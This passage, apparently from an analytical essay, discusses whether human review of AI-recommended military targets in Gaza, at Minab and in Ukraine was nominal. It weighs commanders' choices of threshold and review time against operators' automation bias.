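| High | 400 | 3% | 12 | 6 |

Here the commander's choice of threshold matters much more than how carefully the reviewers work. Raising the threshold prevents 88 wrong approvals even if the reviewers catch no errors, while reviewers who catch half the errors at the low threshold prevent 50. The higher threshold also excludes 512 correct targets, so a commander under pressure may choose the lower one.

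But commanders also influence *c*, because they decide how much time reviewers have, what they can see and whether they get credit for refusing. An officer with 20 seconds may miss errors because of automation bias, or because 20 seconds is too short for anyone to catch them. The critics are therefore often right that approval was nominal, even where the reply correctly states that the operator's psychology had little to do with it.

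The evidence for each explanation varies by war. In Gaza, even the original report of 20-second reviews attributes them to a decision by commanders, so the rules are the better explanation. At Minab, the reports describe both a decision to bypass warnings and too much trust in software, and it is too early to say which mattered more. For Ukraine, nobody has published the records that would show whether analysts reject bad recommendations. The Cipher Brief treats rubber-stamping as already observed in Gaza and therefore likely in Ukraine, but the dispute over Lavender makes this inference weak.
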